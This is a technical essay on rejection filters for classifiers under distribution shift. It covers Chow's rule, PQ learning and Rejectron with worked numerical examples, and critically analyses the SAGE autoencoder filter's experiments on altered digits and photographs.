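Accuracy alone cannot show whether the filter in the example is worth using, because it ignores the 495 lost answers. The usual remedy is to put a price on rejection. Let an error cost 1 and a rejection cost c, perhaps the price of a human check as a fraction of the price of a mistake. If r(x) is the probability that the classifier's answer on input x is wrong, answering costs r(x) on average and rejecting costs c. The cheaper choice is therefore:

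reject x if r(x) > c

This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper. With c = 0.2, the classifier should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires knowing only whether that chance reaches the threshold, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

The blind filter can be priced in the same way. Without it, the 550 errors cost 550. With it, 145 errors remain and there are 900 rejections, for a total of 145 + 900c. The two are equal at:

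c = (550 − 145) / 900 = 405 / 900 = 0.45

So the filter is worth using if rejecting an input is less than 0.45 times as bad as misclassifying one. This threshold is the error rate among the rejected inputs. For the filter that keeps the easier corrupted inputs, the threshold is 465 / 900, or about 0.52.

A filter can pass this test and still be far from the best choice, because the break-even cost is an average over all rejected inputs, while Chow's rule applies to each input separately. The 100 rejected clean inputs include only 5 errors, so rejecting them lowers the total cost only if c is below 0.05. For the corrupted inputs, the limit is 0.5. At c = 0.3, the total cost is 550 with no filter and 415 with the blind filter. Answering every clean input and rejecting every corrupted one costs 50 + 300 = 350, the lowest total possible when only each input's source is known.

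Many users would rather set a target for risk or coverage than a penalty for rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that, for any fixed classifier, the best rule keeps the same form when the aim is the lowest risk at a given coverage or the highest coverage at a given risk. Only the cut-off changes, and for a risk target it can be well above the target. In the example, keeping all 1,000 clean inputs and a random 125 of the corrupted ones gives a selective risk of exactly 10%, even though each of those 125 has a 50% chance of being misclassified. Coverage is then 56%, slightly more than the blind filter achieves at a risk of 13%.

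Chow's rule does not depend on how unfamiliar an input is. Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given the input does not change, and the classifier is fixed, so r(x) does not change either. An input worth answering before the shift is therefore still worth answering after it, even if it has become rare. Unfamiliarity is useful only as a clue to r(x), which is not known exactly and is hardest to estimate where training examples are scarce.

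### The likelihood ratio that a score has to match

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the optimal rule differently. They treat filtering as a hypothesis test of whether the classifier is right or wrong about x. Let p_right and p_wrong be the densities of the inputs it classifies correctly and incorrectly, with clean and shifted inputs pooled. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on such tests, the best confidence score is the likelihood ratio p_right(x) / p_wrong(x). Among all filters that discard the same share of correct answers, the one that rejects inputs with a low ratio lets the fewest errors through.

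This agrees with Chow's rule. If p(x) is the density of all inputs and a is the overall accuracy, then p_right(x) = p(x)(1 − r(x)) / a and p_wrong(x) = p(x) r(x) / (1 − a). Dividing one by the other gives:

p_right(x) / p_wrong(x) = [(1 − r(x)) / r(x)] × [(1 − a) / a]

The second bracket is the same for every input, so sorting inputs by the ratio is the same as sorting them by their chance of error. In the clean-and-corrupted example, the ratio is 7.2 for a clean input and 0.38 for a corrupted one.

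The density p(x) has cancelled out, and p(x) is just what a pure outlier score tries to estimate. Such a score can still be optimal, because only the order of the inputs matters: any score that rises whenever r(x) rises gives the same risk-coverage curve. An outlier score therefore doesn't have to estimate the chance of error, but less familiar inputs must always be more error-prone ones. Wherever that order breaks down, the filter rejects some inputs that are safer than others it keeps. (*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, a 2025 paper, likewise finds that for any rejection cost some density ratio reproduces Chow's rule, but that ratio has to follow the expected loss.)

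Confidence scores can reach the optimum more directly. Heng and Soh prove that the largest softmax probability is optimal if it equals the true chance of a correct answer on every input. The gap between the top two logits is also optimal if that condition holds and the other classes have almost no probability. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, especially on shifted data, but errors in the probabilities don't matter if they leave the ranking of inputs unchanged.

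To bring distance scores closer to the ratio, Heng and Soh divide the labelled training examples into those that the classifier gets right and those that it gets wrong. An ordinary nearest-neighbour score treats both kinds as equally reassuring. With u as the distance from x to its k-th nearest correctly classified example and v as the distance to its k-th nearest misclassified one, their version, written as an outlier score, is:

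s(x) = log u − log v

The score is high when the input lies closer to past errors than to past successes. A short distance to the k-th neighbour implies a high density, so u and v stand in for p_right and p_wrong. Heng and Soh prove that the score approaches the optimum as both sets of examples grow. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly makes no errors on it, so the examples of errors would have to come from other labelled data.

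They tested this with CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels, on ImageNet and six shifted variants. The change cut the average AURC of the nearest-neighbour score from 0.098 to 0.059. The gap between the top two logits, which needs no training data, did slightly better at 0.057, and a combination of the two scores reached 0.050. Each shifted set was mixed with ordinary ImageNet images, so these averages combine gains from separating the two sources with gains from ranking images within each source.

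Density does enter the optimal rule when new classes arrive, because every answer on a new class is wrong. Let q now be the share of new-class inputs and g(x) the density of new-class inputs at x divided by that of familiar ones. If r(x) is the chance of error for an input from a familiar class, Chow's rule becomes:

reject x if r(x) + (1 − c) × q/(1 − q) × g(x) > c

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the rule rejects any input for which g(x) is above 0.25, even if the classifier never errs on familiar inputs of that kind. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proves that a sum of this form is also optimal when the user sets acceptance limits instead of costs. An outlier score supplies only the second term. In the paper's synthetic test, a filter had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of new-class ones. The first term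 alone could not meet these limits. The density ratio alone left an error rate of 15.7% on the familiar inputs it accepted, and adding the first term reduced this to 13.3%.

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive the same kind of rule and report its main practical weakness. When their density ratio estimates were poor, the combined rule often did worse than an older heuristic that used the same estimates.

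Corrupted images of familiar classes make the second term harder to use. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors and found that they often rated correctly classified images from ImageNet-C as more unfamiliar than images from new classes. A threshold strict enough to reject most images from new classes would therefore also reject many correctly classified ones.

### When the unfamiliar inputs are the easy ones

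Filtering lowers accuracy if the inputs it rejects are easier to classify than those it keeps. Narasimhan and colleagues illustrate this with two normally distributed classes on a line. In the version here, the class means are −1 and 1, and both standard deviations are 1. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of x and is right 84.1% of the time. Inputs are most common near zero, where the classes overlap and the classifier does little better than guessing. At x = 3 inputs are rare, but the classifier is wrong on only about one in 400 of them.

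| Inputs kept | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 84.1% |
| x between −2 and 2 | 84% | 81.3% |
| x between −1 and 1 | 48% | 71.5% |
| x below −1 or above 1 | 52% | 95.6% |

The second and third rows show the results of filtering with a perfect density score, and accuracy falls as the filter becomes stricter. The last row shows the reverse filter, which rejects the most familiar half of the inputs and gives much higher accuracy. Filtering with a perfect density estimate can be worse than not filtering, because in this problem an input's distance from the class boundary determines both how rare it is and how easy it is to classify.

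The same can happen between sources. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images from an old camera and 98% of images from a new, sharper one. An outlier filter keeps 950 of 1,000 old images but only 300 of 1,000 new images, because the new images look different. The between-source part is 0.25 × (−0.08) × 0.65 = −0.013. Dividing by the coverage of 0.625 shows that accuracy falls by 2.1 points, from 94.0% to 91.9%.

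A filter that raises accuracy at one threshold can lower it at a stricter one. Tightening the threshold raises accuracy only if the newly rejected inputs have a higher error rate than the inputs that remain. The ViM filter in the comparison by Liang and colleagues did not meet this condition, so its selective risk rose as the threshold tightened.

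## What can be guaranteed when the shift is arbitrary

Measuring a filter's gain requires labels for the shifted inputs. Without them, learning theory still offers a guarantee for filtering, even when an adversary may choose the inputs, but it requires a batch of unlabelled shifted inputs and an assumption about the rule that determines the correct labels. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a plain distance threshold fixed in advance, which uses neither.

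### Why a classifier that always answers has no guarantee

Suppose a classifier sorts numbers into class 0 and class 1, and the correct rule puts every number above some threshold in class 1. The training inputs 1 to 5 belong to class 0 and 11 to 15 belong to class 1, so the threshold lies between 5 and 11. Now suppose every shifted input is 9. Its correct label is 1 if the threshold is 8 and 0 if the threshold is 10, and both thresholds fit the training data. Whichever label the classifier gives, it would be wrong on every shifted input under one of these thresholds.

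This happens even though the correct rule stays the same, as covariate shift requires, and a single threshold would classify both old and new inputs correctly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers a similar theorem, which shows that under covariate shift a learner can have a more than 50% chance of returning a classifier with an error above 50%, even when some classifier does well on both kinds of data.

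A classifier that may abstain can decline to label the 9s, but this option is not enough if the filter fixes its rule before any shifted data arrive. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds one accepted error can repeat it indefinitely. They demonstrated this with SelectiveNet, a network that learns to abstain, trained on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. On a test set that was half capitals, it rejected 46% of the images and had an error rate of 0.8%. When half the test images were instead copies of one misread image per letter, with a single pixel slightly changed in each copy, it rejected 24% and had an error rate of 77%.

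Each near-copy looks ordinary by itself, and you can tell there are far too many of them only by looking at the whole batch. This can also happen without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which might look suspicious as a group even if each one looks normal.

### PQ learning

Their framework, PQ learning, is named after two distributions: P, the source of the training data, and Q, the source of the shifted data. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and produces a classifier and a filter. Two rates measure the result:

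rejection rate on P = share of inputs from P that the filter rejects (its stringency)

error rate on Q = share of all inputs from Q that pass the filter and get a wrong answer

For any P and Q, a PQ learner with enough data must keep the sum of the two rates below any chosen limit with high probability. Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that this guarantee provably requires both the unlabelled inputs and the option to abstain.

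The error rate on Q is the number of errors on accepted inputs divided by the number of all inputs from Q (AUGRC counts errors in the same way), whereas selective risk divides by the number of accepted inputs only. If the error rate is 2% and only 10% of inputs pass, the selective risk is 20%. Tightening a filter can never raise the error rate on Q, though it can raise selective risk. When coverage is low, a PQ guarantee is therefore weaker than it may look.

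### How Rejectron finds inputs to reject

Rejectron, the algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, looks for rival rules that explain the training data equally well. It assumes that the correct labels follow some rule in a known class, such as the class of all thresholds, and that the classifier belongs to the same class and makes no training errors. It then works as follows:

1. Accept every input.
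2. Among the rules that agree with the classifier on every training input, find the rival that disagrees with it on the most accepted test inputs.
3. If those inputs make up more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which the two disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the threshold problem, let the classifier put its threshold at 8, halfway between the classes, and let the true threshold be 9.5. The test batch is 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 9, 9, 10, 12 and 30, so the classifier gets the three 9s wrong. With ε = 0.15, Rejectron runs like this:

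| Round | Rival's threshold | Region of disagreement | Test inputs there | Share of batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | from 8 up to 11 | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 40% | reject the region |
| 2 | 6 | from 6 up to 8 | 6, 7 | 20% | reject the region |
| 3 | none that matters | – | none | 0% | stop |

The filter accepts 2, 4, 12 and 30, and the classifier labels all four correctly. Accuracy rises from 70% to 100% at 40% coverage. The classifier is wrong on three of the six rejected inputs and right on the other three. With ε = 0.25, Rejectron would stop after one round and also accept 6 and 7, which the classifier labels correctly. If the true threshold had been 6, both labels would have been wrong, but two errors in ten inputs would still be within the 25% limit.

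The limit holds because the true rule agrees with the classifier on every training input, so it is one of the possible rivals. Rejectron does not have to identify which one. If the classifier were wrong on accepted inputs making up more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on all of them, and the search could not have stopped.

The filter rarely rejects inputs from P. Every rival agrees with the classifier on the training data, so the filter rejects no training input. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. If the class of rules is simple, a rejection region that is built from so few rules and contains no training inputs is unlikely to contain much of P.

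The VC dimension, d, measures how simple the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination: 1 for thresholds, and k + 1 for linear classifiers with k features. With n training inputs and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

error rate on Q ≤ 2ε\* and rejection rate on P ≤ ε\*

where ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

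For thresholds with δ = 0.05, 10,000 inputs of each kind give limits of 18.7% for errors and 9.4% for rejections. One million of each lower these limits to 2.2% and 1.1%. But for a linear classifier with 999 features, one million inputs give limits of 68% and 34%, which are of little use. A user can lower either limit by changing ε, but this raises the other. Halving the limit on errors roughly doubles the limit on rejections.

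For some classes, no method can bring the expected sum of the two rates below a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled test inputs it has. Halving the sum therefore takes about four times as much labelled data, compared with about twice as much when there is no shift.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions, such as driving. Its controller stops as soon as any of a small set of rivals would act differently.

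### Why the limit on rejections covers P and not Q

In the threshold example, the filter rejected none of the training inputs but 60% of the test batch. No useful limit on rejections from Q could hold for every Q, because Q might consist entirely of inputs whose labels the training data leave open. What does hold is a relation between the two rejection rates, which Goldwasser and colleagues proved and Kalai and Kanade also use:

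rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + statistical distance between P and Q

The statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The rejected region is one such set, so the filter's rejection rates on P and Q differ by at most this distance. For example, at a stringency of 5% and a statistical distance of 0.3, the filter rejects at most 35% of the shifted inputs.

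The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so the relation also applies to a plain distance threshold. The relation probably guarantees little for corrupted images, because faint noise on every pixel can make noisy images almost perfectly distinguishable from clean ones. The statistical distance is then close to 1, even if the classifier is equally accurate on both.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a finer guarantee that helps when P and Q partly overlap. At a stringency of 1%, rejected inputs that are at most three times as common under Q as under P make up at most 3% of Q.

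Because Q is unrestricted, a filter can meet the PQ guarantee while rejecting nearly everyone in a group of people that the training data leave out. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such situations. They would rather developers collect more diverse training data or, in some cases, not use machine learning at all.

### From the theorem to working filters

A simpler approach is to train a second model to distinguish the training inputs from the test batch, then reject any input it confidently assigns to the batch. When Goldwasser and colleagues tried this on the handwritten letters with a suitable cut-off, the error rate was low and there were few rejections on P, for both the capitals and the near-copies. The method works with any separately trained classifier because it uses no training labels.

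Kalai and Kanade show with four points that this shortcut can fail. Suppose the possible rules are straight lines through the origin of a plane, the training inputs are at u and −u, and the test batch also contains v and −v, where v points in a different direction from u. The label of u does not determine the label of v, so the filter should reject v and −v. But no line through the origin can separate v and −v from the training points, because every such line puts v and −v on opposite sides. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, avoids the problem by first dividing the inputs according to the classifier's prediction. Each part then contains one training point and one new point, and a line through the origin can separate the two.

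*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) lists three further obstacles to using Rejectron in practice: it handles only two classes, needs a data set whose size grows with the square of the number of training examples, and has no control over overfitting. Overfitting is the most serious of these for neural networks. A flexible enough network can agree with the classifier on every training image and contradict it on almost any test image, and Rejectron would then reject nearly everything.

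Ginsberg and colleagues train rival networks to disagree with the classifier on the test batch, using a method that works for any number of classes. They weight the objective so that all the disagreements on the batch together count for less than one training example. They then check whether the rivals disagree with the classifier more often on the test batch than on fresh in-distribution data. The test can detect a harmful shift from as few as ten inputs, but it applies to the batch as a whole and does not identify which inputs to reject.

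In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that rejecting individual inputs is essentially as hard computationally as accepting or rejecting a whole test set, which seems easier. So there is probably no fast method that works for every training distribution, even for linear classifiers. For linear classifiers, a learner can avoid this obstacle if it can request labels for points it chooses before seeing the test set.

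The other way round it is to assume something about the training data. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, gave the first efficient PQ learners for several classes of rules, including linear classifiers on normally distributed training inputs. Their filter looks for a polynomial whose square is much larger, on average, over the test batch than over the training data. It then rejects the inputs where that square is largest, almost all of which are outliers. Writing D for the statistical distance, and α and ε for two settings that the user chooses, they prove:

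rejection rate on P ≤ αD + ε/2

rejection rate on Q ≤ (1 + α)D + ε/2

With α = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and D = 0.2, the filter rejects at most 3% of P and 23% of Q. A smaller α reduces rejections but allows the squares to be larger over the accepted inputs, up to 200/α times their average on the training data. The filter is "tolerant" in that a small shift causes few rejections. Earlier efficient algorithms could reject a whole test set because of a tiny shift.

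### Iterative Chow Filtering and the price of a lenient filter

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) presents the filtering step closest to the fixed-classifier setting. The step, called Iterative Chow Filtering, builds a filter for an already trained two-class classifier, using a sample of training inputs and an unlabelled test batch. Like Slice-and-Dice, it processes each predicted class separately.

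After removing the most extreme test inputs, the algorithm searches for a polynomial that is large on average over the accepted test inputs in one predicted class but small over the training inputs in that class. It then finds a cut-off where the share of test inputs above it is at least R times the share of training inputs above it, and rejects everything above the cut-off. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains. The rejected regions together contain at most the whole test batch, so they contain at most about 1/R of the training distribution.

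Let e be the classifier's error rate on P. Let b_P and b_Q be the error rates on P and Q of the best single rule for both, meaning the rule in the assumed class with the lowest total error. The guarantee, for a small ε that shrinks with more data and computation, is:

error rate on Q ≤ b_Q + R(b_P + e) + ε

rejection rate on P ≤ about 1/R

The factor R appears because a region that holds 1% of P can hold nearly R% of Q and still pass. If all the classifier's mistakes fall in that region, the shift multiplies them by R. The table ignores ε and sets b_Q to 1%.

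| R | Rejection rate on P, at most | Error rate on Q, at most, if e = b_P = 1% | Error rate on Q, at most, if e = b_P = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| 20 | 5% | 41% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | no limit | 21% |

If the filter rejects 5% of familiar inputs, a common setting, a classifier that is 99% accurate on familiar data might still be wrong on up to 41% of shifted inputs. This is the upper bound for the worst possible Q, and most real shifts probably cause far fewer errors. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a problem in which the best rule is wrong on up to 1% of the training distribution and, for any method, the error rate on shifted inputs and the rejection rate on familiar inputs add up to at least 3.5% on average.

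A user can estimate e from labelled in-distribution data, but not b_Q. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, separates what is measurable from what is not. For a classifier that answers every input, the error rate on Q is at most b_P + b_Q plus the largest value, over all rules in the class, of:

(rule's disagreement with the classifier on Q) − (rule's error rate on P)

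This quantity is large when some rule fits the training labels well but often disagrees with the classifier on the shifted inputs. Rejectron searches for such rules. The quantity can be estimated without labels from Q. The remaining term, b_P + b_Q, cannot in general be estimated without those labels, and no method can avoid it in the worst case. If the correct labelling rule changes with the shift, b_Q may be large, and this may not be detectable from the unlabelled data.

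Iterative Chow Filtering allows the classifier to come from outside the assumed class, so in principle the classifier could be a neural network. The method does assume that polynomials do not take extreme values too often on inputs from the training distribution. It also assumes that the best rule always lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average gap on the training data is small. Nobody knows whether the correct labels of photographs come close to satisfying this second assumption.

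The computation required also rises steeply with the degree. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 308,505 polynomial terms of degree two or less, and about 16 billion of degree four or less. Using 64 features instead of the pixels reduces these numbers to 2,145 and 814,385, which is more manageable, but the assumptions would then have to hold for those features.

### What this means for a plain distance threshold

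Rejectron accepted the input 30, although it is 15 units from the nearest training input, because every threshold that fits the training data puts it in class 1. The 9s are only 2 units from a training input, but Rejectron rejected them because thresholds that fit the training data can put them in either class. A filter that rejects inputs more than 3 units from the training data would reject only the 30, which the classifier gets right, and accuracy would fall from 70% to 67%.

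A limit of 1.5 units would work better than Rejectron in this example, with 100% accuracy at 50% coverage. But the training data give no reason to choose 1.5 over 3, and if the true threshold were 10.5, the classifier would mislabel the accepted input 10. Rejectron's decision about the input 30 also depends entirely on its assumption. If the correct label went back to 0 above 20, Rejectron would accept a wrong answer.

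A distance threshold can have a guarantee under stronger conditions. Suppose that the classifier labels every training example correctly, and that neither the correct label nor the classifier's prediction changes within a distance τ of any training example. A filter that rejects every input farther than τ from all training examples then lets no errors through, whatever the shift. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) analyses a related rule that gives each input the label of its nearest training example, or "don't know" if that example is farther away than τ. With a smaller τ, the rule's answers are more reliable, but it abstains more often. The guarantee is harder to obtain for a fixed neural network, because its prediction can change within a very short distance.

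Other theorems address whether a filter trained only on in-distribution data can detect out-of-distribution inputs at all. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that this is impossible in several settings and gives conditions under which it is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it can be impossible even if in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs never overlap, because a finite sample cannot determine the boundary between them.

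If a gap of known width τ separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, a nearest-neighbour threshold at τ accepts no out-of-distribution inputs and rejects fewer in-distribution ones as the training set grows. Blur and noise probably leave no such gap, since they can be arbitrarily slight. Even where a gap exists, this guarantee covers only whether an input is out-of-distribution, not whether the classifier would get it wrong.

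## An experiment on transformed digits and photographs

None of these theorems covers a plain threshold in front of an ordinary neural network, so the evidence for that kind of filter has to come from experiments. Schreyer and colleagues' test on altered digits is worth examining closely because the classifier stays fixed and the researchers know exactly how they changed each image. Their score, SAGE (supervised autoencoder for generalizability estimation), is high for familiar images, so the filter keeps every image that scores at or above the threshold.

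### How the score works

A supervised autoencoder learns to rebuild and classify its inputs from the same short code. For the digits, an encoder compresses the 784 pixels of an image into two numbers. A decoder rebuilds the image from those numbers, and a small classifier uses them to predict the digit. Training minimises the sum of reconstruction and classification errors, which tends to give images of the same digit similar codes. The researchers trained this network on a laptop with the 60,000 MNIST training images and no altered ones.

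The filter screens images for a separate classifier, a pretrained ResNet18 that the researchers downloaded and did not modify. The filter needs that classifier's training data but not its weights, features or predictions, so one filter could work with any classifier trained on MNIST. The drawback is that the filter has no information about which images this particular classifier is likely to misclassify.

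For each new image, the filter computes three measures:

- the average distance from the image's code to the codes of the 100 nearest training images
- the reconstruction error
- the small classifier's confidence in its top class, with the logits rescaled on 2,000 held-out images so that confidence matches accuracy more closely

The three have different units, so the filter converts each one to an exceedance probability, the share of training images with a more extreme value. More extreme means farther from its neighbours, worse rebuilt or less confidently classified. The SAGE score is the geometric mean of the three probabilities:

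SAGE(x) = (E₁ × E₂ × E₃)^(1/3)

Suppose half the training images are farther from their neighbours than a new image is, 2% have a larger reconstruction error, and 30% get a less confident prediction. The new image's score is (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.144. The filter keeps the image at a threshold of 0.1 and drops it at 0.15.

Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, a low value for any one of them can be enough to reject an image. If the decoder rebuilds an image worse than it rebuilds any training image, E₂ is zero and so is the score, however confident the classifier is. Schreyer and colleagues report that some pure colour noise got perfect confidence but was easy to detect with the other two measures.

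A measure that gives an unfamiliar image too high a probability has less influence on the score, because no probability can exceed 1. Blurred photographs had a lower reconstruction error than the training photographs, which is the weakness of autoencoders described earlier. If this low error gives a blurred photograph an E₂ of 0.95 but the other two probabilities are each 0.09, the score is 0.197, and a threshold of 0.2 still rejects the photograph.

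### What a threshold costs on familiar images

A threshold of 0.1 kept 93.7% of the training digits, which is a stringency of 6.3%. The gap between threshold and stringency depends on how much the three measures overlap.

Over the training images, each exceedance probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the three were independent, the share of training images with a score below t would be:

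t³ × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −3 ln t

For t = 0.1, L is 6.91 and the share that fails is 0.001 × (1 + 6.91 + 23.86) = 3.2%, so 96.8% of the images would pass. If all three measures instead ranked the images identically, the score would equal each probability and exactly 10% would fail.

| Threshold | Familiar images rejected if the measures are independent | Familiar images rejected if they rank images identically |
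|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 7.7% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 14.0% | 20% |

The actual 6.3% is about twice the figure for independent measures and nearly halfway to the figure for identical ones. The training digits' average score, 0.444, also lies between the values for independent measures (0.422) and identical ones (0.5). Schreyer and colleagues call the measures "independent", which seems too strong. Schreyer's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Generalization of Machine Learning Models for Oncology Informatics* (2025), includes a later version of the study and calls them "largely independent".

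The overlap is to be expected. When the researchers mapped the codes of the training digits, each digit formed a cluster. Confidence was lowest between the clusters and at the centre of the map, and reconstruction error was highest near the centre and at the edges of clusters. An image near the centre is therefore likely to look unusual on both measures for much the same reason.

### The tests and their results

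The researchers altered 8,000 MNIST test images in eight ways, producing 64,000 images. The alterations were a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, swapping light and dark, blurring, light noise, heavy noise, a slight stretch and a strong stretch. For CIFAR-10 they also used solarising, which inverts only the bright parts of an image, and posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels.

The photographs needed a larger encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, that compressed each image's 3,072 pixel values into 16 numbers. The classifier was an unmodified ResNet34. For both data sets, the researchers compared six thresholds: 0 (no filter), 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. They evaluated altered images separately from unaltered ones, so none of the gains below comes from replacing altered images with clean ones.

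| Altered images | Threshold | Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.05 | F1 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.2 | average precision | 0.44 | 0.86 |

Average precision treats every photograph as ten yes-or-no questions (is it a horse, is it a ship, and so on) and sorts the questions for all photographs by the probability the network gives to "yes". It is high when the correct classes come near the top of this list. This differs from accuracy, so the second row doesn't mean that the network got 86% of the remaining photographs right.

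Confident mistakes therefore lower average precision more than low-confidence ones. Suppose a network classifies three of four photographs correctly. If the mistake ranks just below the three correct answers, and the fourth photograph's true class comes next, average precision is 0.95. If the mistake ranks first instead, average precision falls to 0.68, although accuracy is still 75%. A filter that removes confident mistakes on noisy photographs could raise average precision by much more than it raises accuracy.

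The scores for digits may have the same problem. Schreyer and colleagues call them F1 scores, but the figure they cite plots average precision, and their methods section describes only average precision for this step.

A third test used measurements of 4,177 abalone, a kind of shellfish, instead of images. The guarded model predicted the number of rings in the shell from eight features such as length and weight. The researchers altered the data by adding noise, deleting features, or doubling and halving the values. The prediction error fell as the threshold rose, so the method isn't restricted to classifiers or images.

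### How many correct answers the filter discards

Schreyer and colleagues plot the share of images that passes for each alteration, and describe the order in the text without giving percentages. Inverted and very noisy digits had the lowest scores, slightly stretched digits had some of the highest, and most altered digits scored zero or close to it. Among the photographs, horizontally flipped ones passed about as often as unaltered ones. This is the right result for a filter, since a horse is no harder to recognise when its photograph is flipped.

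The altered digits have an average score of 0.075, so coverage at a threshold of 0.2 can be at most 37.5%. The average sets no such limit at 0.05, the threshold of the headline result. Because the actual coverage is missing, the next table shows what the filter must have discarded at four assumed levels of coverage, if 0.76 and 0.90 are accuracies.

| Assumed coverage | Accuracy on the rejected digits | Correct answers lost per error removed |
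|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 2.6 |
| 40% | 67% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 55% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.25 |

Because most scores were near zero, the first two rows are probably closer to the truth than the last. If so, the filter discarded at least two correct answers for every error. The filter would be worth using at 40% coverage only if rejecting a digit is less than a third as bad as misreading one.

### Removing whole alterations or sorting within them

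If each alteration counts as a source, the filter's gain may come from filtering between sources, within them, or both. The published results don't separate the two, because they give the guarded network's performance only for all altered images together, except for the flips.

The whole improvement on the digits could be a between-source gain. Suppose the network classifies 90% of images correctly under three of the alterations and averages 68% under the other five. Its overall accuracy is then 76%. A filter that keeps images from the first three and rejects the rest raises accuracy to 90%, even if it doesn't separate easy images from hard ones within any alteration. The scores follow the type and strength of the alteration closely, which makes a large between-source gain likely.

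There is also some evidence for a within-source gain. Accuracy rose with the threshold even on unaltered images, which all come from a single source and include the training images. But this improvement may come from the one measure of the three that uses a classifier's confidence, rather than from the two measures of unfamiliarity, because a digit that is ambiguous to one network is often ambiguous to another.

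### Digits that flip into other digits

The flips are a special case because their effect depends on the digit, and Schreyer and colleagues sort them into three groups. The image counts below assume 800 test images per digit because the researchers balanced the classes.

| Effect of the flip | Digits | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Still the same digit | 0, 1, 8, and 3 flipped vertically | 5,600 |
| No longer a legible digit | 4, 6, 7, 9, and 3 flipped horizontally | 7,200 |
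| Reads as a different digit | 2 and 5 | 3,200 |

The third group contains the "imposters", which the researchers say they removed from the analysis. Removing them is reasonable because their labels are no longer correct, but it also improves the filter's results. The researchers acknowledge that SAGE can't recognise imposters, because a flipped 5 looks like an ordinary 2. The filter would also miss this kind of error if a clinic loaded its scans upside down.

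It is also unclear whether every result excludes the imposters. The figure captions give a total of 64,000 altered images, which is eight alterations of each of the 8,000 digits. Without the imposters, the total would be 60,800. The imposters make up 5% of the full set, but if a filter kept all of them and half of the other images, they would make up 9.5% of the images it kept.

The illegible flips matter more for the main result. If 0.76 is an accuracy, the network made roughly 15,000 errors. If it misread nearly all of the 7,200 illegible flips, they would account for about half of the total. The result of the digit test may therefore depend heavily on whether the filter rejects mirrored 4s and 7s, which few real systems are likely to encounter.

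### The comparisons that are missing

The researchers compared SAGE with each of its three measures used alone, and the guarded network was more accurate with the combined score. However, they compared the scores at equal thresholds rather than equal coverage. A threshold of 0.1 on a single exceedance probability rejects 10% of the training digits, while the same threshold on the SAGE score rejects 6.3%. On altered digits, SAGE could reject either more or fewer images than a single measure. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.4, 0.001 and 0.3 scores 0.049, so SAGE rejects it at a threshold of 0.05, but a filter that uses only the first measure keeps it. Some of SAGE's advantage may therefore come from rejecting more images.

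For this comparison, the researchers added a ninth kind of altered digit, with pixel values on the wrong scale, to show how overconfident a classifier can be. That choice puts confidence at a disadvantage. The dissertation describes the experiment but omits the comparison.

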